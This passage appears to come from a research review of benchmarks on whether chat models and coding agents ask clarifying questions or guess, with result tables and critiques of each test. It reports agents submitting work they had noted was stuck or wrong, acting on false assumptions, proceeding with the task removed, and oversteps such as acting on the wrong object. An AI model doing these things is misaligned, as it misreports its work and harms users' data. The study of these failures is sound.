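Models might learn to guess from demonstrations. If the assistant in the demonstrations nearly always answers at once, a model that learns to imitate it will do the same, before any reward is involved. The habit may even start in pretraining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), attributes unwarranted guessing to next-word prediction as well as to evaluations that score only accuracy.

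Adding clarifying questions to the demonstrations may not be enough to make a model ask them. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 1,300 dialogues that included clarification. The models became more accurate but asked no questions on the main test, even when the request was ambiguous. The models were small and the fine-tuning was short, so larger or better-chosen sets of demonstrations might still work. But the result suggests that a shortage of questions in the demonstrations is not the only reason models fail to ask.

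A model might also fail to notice that anything is missing. An agent that sees only one branch as "old" has no reason to ask which one the programmer means. In the same experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model with no clarification training could choose at each step whether to ask or answer. It asked about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, so it was evidently able to ask, but it did not ask more often where asking would help.

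Written reasoning can sometimes reveal whether a model noticed that information was missing. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts on their tasks and found that OpenAI's models rarely detected the gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway in 45% of one category of its failures, so failure to notice cannot explain those cases. It is harder to show that a model did not notice a gap, because it may register one without writing about it.

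The cause could instead be the harness, which includes the instructions and tools that developers give the model. Developers may tell an agent to work independently, or give it no tool for contacting the user, and an agent that follows such an instruction will guess regardless of what its training rewarded. Trinh and colleagues note that the coding agent Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, so a missing tool cannot explain every case. Researchers can measure the effect of the instructions by changing them while keeping the model the same.

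Finally, the agent may be right not to ask. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about her but not help the agent choose, whereas asking when she has to arrive could settle the choice. Their measure of a question's value depends on how well the agent itself would use the reply, while the usual value of information assumes an ideal decision-maker. Questions have no value if the agent ignores the replies, and they can do harm if it misunderstands them. An agent that rarely asks may therefore be choosing sensibly given its limitations, although a developer would still want to correct them.

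### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation leads to a prediction that an experiment could contradict. The table includes the single-turn hypothesis, which is that raters undervalue clarifying questions because they don't see how the conversation continues.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters undervalue questions | Raters favour questions more once they see what follows | Raters already favour useful questions when they see only one response |
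| Nobody answers in training | Agents ask more if a user replies during training | Agents stop asking even though replies help them succeed |
| Holding back earns nothing | Credit for "I don't know" reduces guessing | Guessing is just as common with such credit |
| Questions are too rare to reinforce | Making an agent try useful questions early in training leads it to ask more later | Asking does not spread, though the early questions succeed |
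| Demonstrations contain few questions | Demonstrations with more questions lead to more asking | The model asks often after fine-tuning and stops only in later training |
| The model does not notice the gap | The model asks once someone points out the gap | The model describes the gap and guesses anyway |
| The harness calls for autonomy | The same model asks more without the instruction | Removing the instruction changes nothing |
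| The question is not worth its cost | The model asks more when mistakes are serious and questions are cheap | The model guesses even then |

These explanations can overlap. Training only on complete requests does little to teach a model to look for missing information, so its failure to notice gaps may itself result from outcome training. A model that never asks questions also gets no practice in using the answers, which makes its questions less useful and training less likely to reward asking.

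If a model asks fewer questions after outcome training, any of the three outcome-reward mechanisms could be responsible. Researchers could distinguish them by training copies of the same model with one change each. One copy would have a user who replies, another would get credit for abstaining, and a third would have to begin some attempts with a question.

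## Tests of chat models: whether they notice missing information and whether they ask

When a chat model answers an underspecified request without asking a question, it may have missed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. The response can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A model that notices missing information mainly needs an incentive to ask for it, while one that doesn't must first learn to look for it.

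### Recognising ambiguity on request

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used the same questions to test separately whether models recognise ambiguity and how they respond to it. They drew 1,000 factual questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators wrote out the different readings of each ambiguous question. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", since several films have that character. They tested ten models, none of them recent: six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two small open models.

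In the first test, ten models responded to the questions, and another model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the second test, Su and Cardie told each of the ten models that it was an expert at analysing ambiguity, defined the term, and asked whether each question was ambiguous. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
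|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 50.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 58.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 36.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

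Nine of the ten models classified most of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie report that models typically answered more than 95% of the time. On the ambiguous questions, seven models exceeded that rate, and the lowest rate was 86%. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but do not show it.

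The models' judgments of clear questions weaken this conclusion. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, as well as 65% of the questions that annotators had rewritten to remove the ambiguity. Averaging each model's accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions gives between 51% and 62%, while random guessing would give 50%.

A rough correction for guessing is possible. Suppose GPT-4o truly recognised a share s of the ambiguous questions, and called the rest ambiguous as readily as it did the clear ones. Then

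s + (1 − s) × 0.619 = 0.803,

so s is about 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.49 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.05 for Qwen2.5-14B. On this estimate, the two OpenAI models recognised about half of the ambiguous questions on request and asked about fewer than one in a hundred. Qwen2.5-14B recognised hardly any ambiguity in the first place. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more than any other model, but it asked about clear questions just as often, so its questions are not a sign that it noticed anything.

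Su and Cardie also repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked on 2.4% of ambiguous questions, down from 4.9%. GPT-4o recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a cue that the question has an answer, without checking whether it still has several readings.

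GPT-5 nano's labels are not entirely consistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% should therefore be labeled as only an answer, but the reported figure is 91.7%. This gap is larger than any model's rate of asking, but those rates are so low for all ten models that the finding that they rarely ask probably holds.

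### Whether the models noticed while answering

In the second test, the model was told there might be an ambiguity and was asked to list the competing readings. Recognizing the ambiguity after this prompting does not show that the model noticed it while answering.

What a model writes while it works is more direct evidence of whether it notices missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines what agents write while researching a question on the web, and reports that they most often proceeded without mentioning that anything was missing. This result gives little support to the idea that models usually notice missing information but don't tell the user.

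The first test also favoured direct answers, because Su and Cardie told the models to answer the question, which gave them a reason not to reply with one of their own.

The test also gives no credit for an answer that covers several readings. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. A model could reply that Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. This reply reveals the ambiguity and spares the user a question, but under Su and Cardie's definitions it counts only as an answer. Su and Cardie do not report how often the models gave such replies.

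Newer models also rarely ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. They also built VagueBench from 250 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. Each request has a complete version and two vaguer ones, and the vaguest keeps little more than the topic. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3.6%. One response can hardly cover everything that such a user might want, so these low rates are better evidence of a fault than the rates on factual questions.

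Zhang and Bao's team then added a prompt that encouraged questions. The open model Qwen3.5-27B had asked questions in response to about 2% of the vaguest requests, and the prompt raised that to about 47%. The team takes this as confirmation that training had suppressed an ability the model already had. But the prompt also raised the rate on complete requests from 1.6% to 42.8%, so the model showed little ability to tell which requests needed a question.

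### Problems with a known gap

AmbigQA depends on annotators' opinions about what a question could mean. Researchers can avoid some disagreement over this by removing information from a complete problem. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) does this in AskBench, using 400 questions from existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model removes important details or makes them vague, then lists what is now missing. Another model plays the user, revealing a detail only if the tested model asks for it, and marks the final answer. The tested model must answer within three turns. AskBench counts a clarifying question as needed as long as anything on the list is still missing.

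Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obtained everything on the list before answering in only about 12% of cases. They still answered correctly in 57% and 50% of cases, respectively, compared with average accuracies of about 93% and 82% on the complete versions of the four tests. The comparison is approximate because AskBench samples only 100 questions from each test. Even so, both models evidently got many questions wrong because they lacked details that the simulated user would have supplied if asked.

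Gemini must also have been right in at least 44% of cases without having the full list. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since some questions are multiple choice. In other cases the missing details may not have mattered. One question asks for the cause of a patient's chest pain, and the list includes his age and history of diabetes, though a clear heart trace might settle the diagnosis without either. *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a paper on medical questions, notes that few evaluations check whether the missing information could still change the conclusion. AskBench therefore overstates how often a question was needed.

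A second set of 400 questions in AskBench contains false claims instead of gaps. Gemini corrected every false claim before answering in 75% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 60%. Models may notice false claims more easily than missing details because the claims appear in the text. They can also correct a claim and answer in the same response, without waiting for the user. The difference between the two sets is therefore consistent with both a failure to notice gaps and a reluctance to stop for a reply.

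*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests models on problems that provably lack information. Each problem has variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target to work out. A problem is underspecified if the rules and known values do not determine the target. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, nobody can calculate how many are left without knowing how many she had. One more value is always enough to solve a QuestBench problem, whereas an ambiguous question in AmbigQA has an answer for every reading. In QuestBench, the model picks a question from a list, so the test measures whether it can identify what is missing but not whether it would ask unprompted.

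OpenAI's o1-preview picked a correct question for 91% of the arithmetic word problems, but for only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. Weak reasoning does not fully explain the failures. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for other models, keeping only the logic problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, accuracy at picking the question hardly changed.

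Models could also either solve a problem or reply "not sure". In the planning set, 41.8% of the problems lacked necessary information, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to only 0.7% of all the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. Claude therefore failed to flag at least 89% of the incomplete problems. The instructions included a warning that information might be missing, so a warning does not guarantee that models will notice a gap that is hard to find.

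QuestBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to problems with several missing values and to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It tested each problem with every possible answer, so a model could not do well by always guessing the most likely one. Recent models reliably solved the equation-based arithmetic problems, even with several values missing. On harder problems, the models recognised that they needed more information but underestimated how much. When a logic problem lacked two values, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also often stopped asking too early. A model can therefore notice a gap, ask a sensible question about it and still proceed by assuming the rest.

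### When a question is due

Even when a question is missing information, asking about it may not be useful for every model. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the correct answers that a question allows, from model ambiguity, the correct answers that a particular model can give. Under their rule, a model that can name who voiced the snake in both films should ask which film the user means. A model that can answer for only one film should give that answer, and a model that can answer for neither should abstain.

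By this standard, some of the direct answers in Su and Cardie's first test may have been appropriate. Without Wikipedia passages, even the best model they tested could answer every reading correctly for only 22% of the ambiguous questions. For the others, the model would sometimes have been unable to help even after the user clarified the question.

Asking a clarifying question can be worthwhile even if the model knows only one of the answers. Suppose a question could refer to a 1967 film or a 2016 film, 60% of users mean the 2016 film, and the model knows the answer only for that one. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, asking gains nothing, because the model can help only that 60% in either case. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking, and then admitting ignorance to users who meant the 1967 film, scores 0.6 before any penalty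 for the interruption. To ask, the model only has to realise that there is another film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations that a model recognises but for which it has no answer.

They also found errors in AmbigQA's labels. Annotators had marked a question about the latest version of the iPhone's software as ambiguous and created different readings by adding different years to it. A model that gives the latest version is right, but a test that relies on these labels counts its answer as a failure to ask.

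VagueBench has a similar problem with its milder variants, which obscure the task but keep the details. One asks the model to "work on" an article but still specifies five bullet points on the economic implications. The user obviously wants a summary, but VagueBench counts a direct answer as a mistake. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on only 1.6% of the milder requests, compared with 10.8% of the vaguest ones, so it did ask more when more was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked at about the same rate on both (8.8% and 8.4%).

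### The first claim and the question of cause

These tests support the claim that chat models proceed when they should ask. The strongest evidence comes from AskBench, where missing details lowered accuracy and a user was available to supply them, and from the vaguest requests in VagueBench. The tests do not establish how often models make this mistake, because none of them measures how much an interruption inconveniences a real user. For the factual questions in AmbigQA, even a small inconvenience could make a direct answer the better choice.

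Su and Cardie attribute the rarity of questions to training that rewards responses human annotators find helpful. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* attributes it to training that concentrates on single responses and rewards direct answers. Neither study compared a model before and after such training, so their results cannot show whether the training made questions rarer.

The low asking rates could be explained equally well by training demonstrations that contain few questions or by a reward for finished answers. The failures in QuestBench look more like a lack of skill, because the model only had to pick a question from a list, though outcome training could have contributed to that lack of skill too.

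## Tests of agents: whether they ask when a task cannot be finished without help

A chat model usually has the whole request before it writes anything, but an agent may discover a gap only after it has read the code or opened the database. By then it already has work under way that it could finish by guessing. To test whether agents ask at that point, researchers need tasks that no agent can complete alone. They also need a user simulator, usually another language model, to answer the agent's questions.

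### HiL-Bench and its scores

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), describes 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks from the data company Scale AI. The tasks contain 1,131 deliberate gaps. About 42% are missing values, such as when a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

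In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should ask for whatever it cannot find out itself, so an agent that guesses is not obeying an order to work alone. A language model plays this human colleague and replies only "irrelevant question" when a question targets none of the gaps in the task. Each question can fill at most one gap, so asking for all the details at once does not work.

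Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it could ask questions but see only the task description.

Ask-F1 measures how well an agent asks. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of the gaps that its questions resolve:

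Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose a task has four gaps, and an agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different gap. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and Ask-F1 is about 0.67. An agent that needs 40 questions to resolve all four gaps has a precision of 0.1 and an Ask-F1 of about 0.18. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the other three values scores higher, at 0.40, although only the 40 questions make it possible to finish the task. Ask-F1 thus penalizes unnecessary questions, and a real user might penalize them more or less heavily.

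The table gives the results in per cent. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 | 5 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 Pro | 86 | 17 | 23.0 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 60.0 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
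| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72 | 3 | 25.5 | 69.2 | 35.7 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 Pro | 64 | 2 | 30.8 | 60.6 | 37.9 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 7 | 38.2 | 56.6 | 41.6 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 12 | 35.8 | 27.7 | 28.2 |

A longer table in the same paper, covering ten models, has slightly different pass rates, such as 39% on database tasks and 9% on coding tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. Precision differs more between the two tables. For GPT-5.3-Codex on database tasks, it is 25% in one and 55% in the other. The Ask-F1 figures for coding are also two to four points lower than the F1 formula gives for the precision and recall beside them, perhaps because Elfeki and colleagues averaged them differently. The fall in pass rates is far too large for these discrepancies to matter.

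### What a HiL-Bench failure means

These pass rates don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without help, and they rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. Everyday requests have many such gaps, and an agent that guesses how to fill them will usually be right.

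The agent must also resolve every gap to pass, which magnifies each miss. If an agent resolves each gap with probability 0.62, independently of the others, it resolves all four gaps in a task with probability 0.62⁴, or about 0.15. The probability of doing so in at least one of three independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.62⁴)³ ≈ 0.38.

That is also Claude's actual pass rate on database tasks. The same calculation gives 34% for Gemini, which again matches its actual rate. The match is partly luck, since real attempts are not independent and a fully informed agent can still fail. For GPT-5.4 Pro the calculation gives less than 1%, but the actual rate is 17%, perhaps because it asked most of its questions in a few tasks. Still, the arithmetic shows how a model can find most of the gaps and fail most of the tasks. Recall is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how often an agent asks when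 it should.

### How the models failed

The two OpenAI models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although tasks had nearly four gaps on average. Most of their failures on database tasks came from false beliefs that they never questioned. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column for economic resilience to find places with stable economic conditions, even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist.

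Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions on database tasks than any other model, at 6.6 per task, but over half of them did not address the missing information. On coding tasks it asked only 2.7 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five questions on both kinds of task. Its questions were well aimed on database tasks, but nearly three-quarters of its questions on coding tasks did not address any missing information.

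Claude was also the only model that wrote that a task was impossible. In nine of 20 failed attempts where it had nobody to ask, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, which is the 45% reported earlier. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20. GPT-5.3-Codex submitted work despite evidence that it was wrong in 12 of 34 comparable failures. With so few cases, the difference between the two models is not reliable.

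The language model Claude Sonnet 4 classified the failures. Its classifications were very similar when it repeated the task, but they could still be wrong. The researchers checked samples by hand while refining the model's instructions.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that each model family has a stable way of failing, "baked in by training". But in their longer table, GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the gaps in coding tasks and 52% of those in database tasks, about twice as many as GPT-5.4. Such a large change between releases casts doubt on the idea that the pattern is a fixed trait of a developer's models. Training is a plausible cause, but the study did not compare these models at different stages of training.

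### Results on newer models

GPT-5.5 had the best overall pass rate in that table, 29%. By autumn 2026, the top three models in Scale Labs' ranking had all scored more than twice that. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. These scores are presumably pass rates over three attempts, as in Scale Labs' earlier ranking.

Better coding alone could hardly explain the rise, because the older models already passed most of the tasks when given full information. The newer models must be finding more of the missing information, unless they have seen the tasks before. Scale Labs has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. It keeps the other 100 private as a safeguard, but the ranking does not show separate scores for them.

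OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks questions "when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, the company's coding agent, it can work on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and Astra still fails about a third of the tasks on Scale Labs' ranking. Even so, the weak results from early 2026 no longer describe the best agents. Developers have reduced whatever kept the older models from asking, presumably without giving up reinforcement learning.

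### Detecting a gap and using the reply

An agent that fails a HiL-Bench task may have overlooked missing information, asked a poor question or misused the answer. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests for each of these failures separately, using 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report to a vague summary and also played a user who had the original.

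In the detection test, agents received either the full report or the summary, chosen at random, with one of three versions of the instructions. The neutral version told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate version told it to check carefully that it had everything it needed, and the strong version told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent asked, in per cent.

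| Model | Summary, neutral | Full report, neutral | Summary, moderate | Full report, moderate | Summary, strong | Full report, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 58 | 10 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 91 | 24 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 91 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
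| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama did so in nearly every case, whether or not anything was missing. The strong instructions made Claude Sonnet 4 ask more about the summaries and slightly less about the full reports, so it could evidently tell them apart. Qwen 3 Coder never asked in the detection test, but not because it was unable to form questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions compulsory in another experiment, it asked about six per report, more than any other model.

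The detection test counts only questions an agent asks in its first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues justify the limit by noting that models rarely recover if they fail to engage early. But Claude's results on HiL-Bench suggest that some agents need to explore before they can see what is missing. Under the three-turn limit, their later questions would count as failures to ask. On the other hand, the summaries leave out code and error messages that real vague reports often include, so the gaps should have been unusually easy to spot.

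In the experiment that required models to ask questions, all six solved significantly more problems than from the summary alone, but significantly fewer than from the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-report performance, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training leaves more capable models less prepared to use what a user tells them. The drop in percentage from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 is weak evidence for this, because the two models solved similar numbers of problems after asking. Sonnet 4's percentage is lower because it solved more problems from the full reports.

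There is more direct evidence that some agents used replies poorly. Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code for the files to change even after the user had identified them. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. Sonnet's better coding must account for some of that difference.

### Gaps that matter and gaps that do not

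An agent also needs to recognise when it can finish a task without asking. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this by deleting one or two pieces of information from long tasks and running agents to see whether the deletion matters. It calls a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds. Of its 285 incomplete tasks, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign.

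Agents attempted each task three times with a simulated user available and three times without. The table covers 100 coding tasks and 100 tasks that require a range of software tools. All figures are percentages, and a model again passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tool use: attempts with a question | Tool use: passed without user | Tool use: passed with user | Coding: attempts with a question | Coding: passed without user | Coding: passed with user |
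|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 47 | 78 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 46 | 72 | 12 | 69 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 42 | 74 | 81 | 69 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 39 | 71 | 11 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 44 | 65 | 0 | 73 | 72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 73% of its attempts at tool-use tasks but in only 11% of its attempts at coding tasks. Having a user to ask did not improve its pass rate on the coding tasks, though it had passed 96% of them before details were removed, so those details would probably have helped. GPT-5.2 asked in most of its coding attempts, and its pass rate was 22 points higher with a user than without one. On tool-use tasks, having a user raised both models' pass rates by 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Another language model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in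 38% of the attempts in which it asked questions.

The third set consisted of 85 incomplete versions of 13 office tasks. The models passed 54% to 69% of the original tasks, but only 29% to 34% of the incomplete versions when they had no user to ask. Access to a user raised pass rates by only four to seven points, a small part of the drop, even though GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of attempts and Sonnet 4.5 in 79%.

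Pu and colleagues also varied what the instructions told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the user was described as a supervisor waiting to answer, 124 when the user was described as a busy executive, and 186 with neither description. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt on outcome-critical tasks for the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks for the executive, with the other combinations in between. An agent that weighed the value of a question against the demand on the user's time would behave in roughly this way, so some of the model's restraint is sensible. But asking the executive fewer questions also made it less successful. Asking raised its average progress through the tasks by 16.7 percentage points with the executive and 25.6 with the supervisor.

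The wording of a request can affect whether an agent notices that information is missing. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents than deleting it, because they often confidently assumed the wrong meaning. The 285 tasks use deletion, so they may understate how often agents overlook gaps in loosely worded requests.

### Acting when the task itself is missing

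In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the missing information obvious by replacing the entire task description with "xxxx". They interrupted recorded attempts in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (an online shop). The agent could still see its earlier actions and the current situation. They instructed it to write an analysis and then either act or ask a question.

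When the task was missing, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted at similar rates, and three Qwen models acted in at least 88% of responses in every environment. In some responses, the model acknowledged that the task was missing and acted anyway, so failure to notice does not explain every case.

The agent was more likely to act when the situation suggested a next step. For example, if an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, the obvious next step is to put the book there, even though the user may have wanted it on the desk. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a cue and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a place or a method.

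Acting on a cue can be reasonable. The recorded actions came from an agent that knew the task, so a walk to the shelf is evidence about the goal. Some actions, such as opening a cupboard, also do little harm. The rates therefore measure how readily the models proceed without a stated goal, not how often they do the wrong thing.

Liu and colleagues then looked for a cause in training. They fine-tuned seven open models on demonstrations with complete task descriptions and measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token as it writes. Attention to the task description tended to fall during training, while attention to the current situation rose. Attention is an imperfect measure of what a model uses, since later tokens can carry information about the task, so Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with one for which the demonstrated action was wrong. In most settings, the models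 repeated that action more often as training progressed. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

One proposed explanation is that a model can predict a demonstrated purchase either by checking the product against the user's request or by learning that a purchase usually follows once every option on the page has been selected. Both methods predict the demonstration equally well, so training does not favour checking the request. Demonstrations alone could therefore teach an agent to go ahead without checking, even with no raters or reward for completion. But reinforcement learning had a similar effect on one small model, so the problem is not specific to demonstrations.

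As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applies when a demonstrated response becomes too easy to predict from the wrong task, compared with the model's starting point. The penalty raised the average success of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. Because success was measured on complete tasks, it remains unclear whether the penalty would also make an agent ask when the task is missing.

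### Too few questions, poor questions or unnoticed gaps

HiL-Bench, Ambig-SWE and LHAW all found that agents do much worse when information is missing, and that most recover only part of the loss when they can ask for it. Their results differ on which models ask too little. GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model in LHAW, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro asked least in HiL-Bench. The models, instructions and tasks differed, so neither result shows how OpenAI's models behave in general.

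The type of task matters for some models. Claude and Gemini found fewer of the gaps in HiL-Bench's coding tasks than in its database tasks, and every model that LHAW tested on both coding and tool use asked less often about code. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so many common programming practices that they can always make a plausible guess. Models have no such default for a business rule in a company's database.

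Agents that do ask often choose the wrong questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The tasks left out some facts that would change the best plan and similar facts that would not. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not, so their questions were only slightly better targeted than questions asked without regard to the decision.

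Other agents keep investigating when they should ask. Searching cannot show, for example, which of two people with the same description the user meant. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports on DiscoBench, a test in which a team at Tencent and Tsinghua University gave eleven models ambiguous research questions. Without a hint that a question might be ambiguous, the best model answered 43.1% correctly, and repeated searching often did worse than guessing.

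All of these agents could ask someone for help, so the lack of a tool for asking cannot explain why they guessed. Their training could explain it, since an agent that learned in environments where nobody replied might keep guessing even when somebody would answer. HiL-Bench, Ambig-SWE and LHAW cannot test this because they examine models only after training.

Simulated users may also make asking look more useful than it is. Zhou recorded 79 sessions with 19 people and found that 43% of their replies to an agent's wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary user simulator. If the programmer who wants a branch deleted gave a useful reply only 57% of the time, the value of asking her would fall from 0.3 to about 0.17. That still exceeds the 0.1 penalty for interrupting her, but an agent with slightly better evidence about which branch she meant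 would be right to guess.

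## Tests of agents: what they do when they guess, and how much the surrounding software matters

HiL-Bench counts both a wrong guess and an abandoned task as failures. But for the programmer who wants a branch deleted, an abandoned task is much safer than a wrong guess because it leaves all her branches intact. Measuring the harm from guessing requires a record of what the agent changed. Several benchmarks from 2026 keep such a record, and three of them also run the same model in more than one harness, which helps separate the model's effect from that of the surrounding software.

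### Acting on the wrong object

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench from 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each request (2,208 in all), varying how clearly it states the intended action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The vaguer versions identify the target with phrases such as "the old one", which fit several objects. The agents worked in isolated containers without confirmation prompts, so no person could stop a bad action. A program compared each container's state before and after the run.

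A run is a safe success if the agent does what the user intended and nothing else. It is an overstep if the agent acts on the wrong object or does more than the task required. Deleting the right branch with a command that also removes other things is therefore an overstep.

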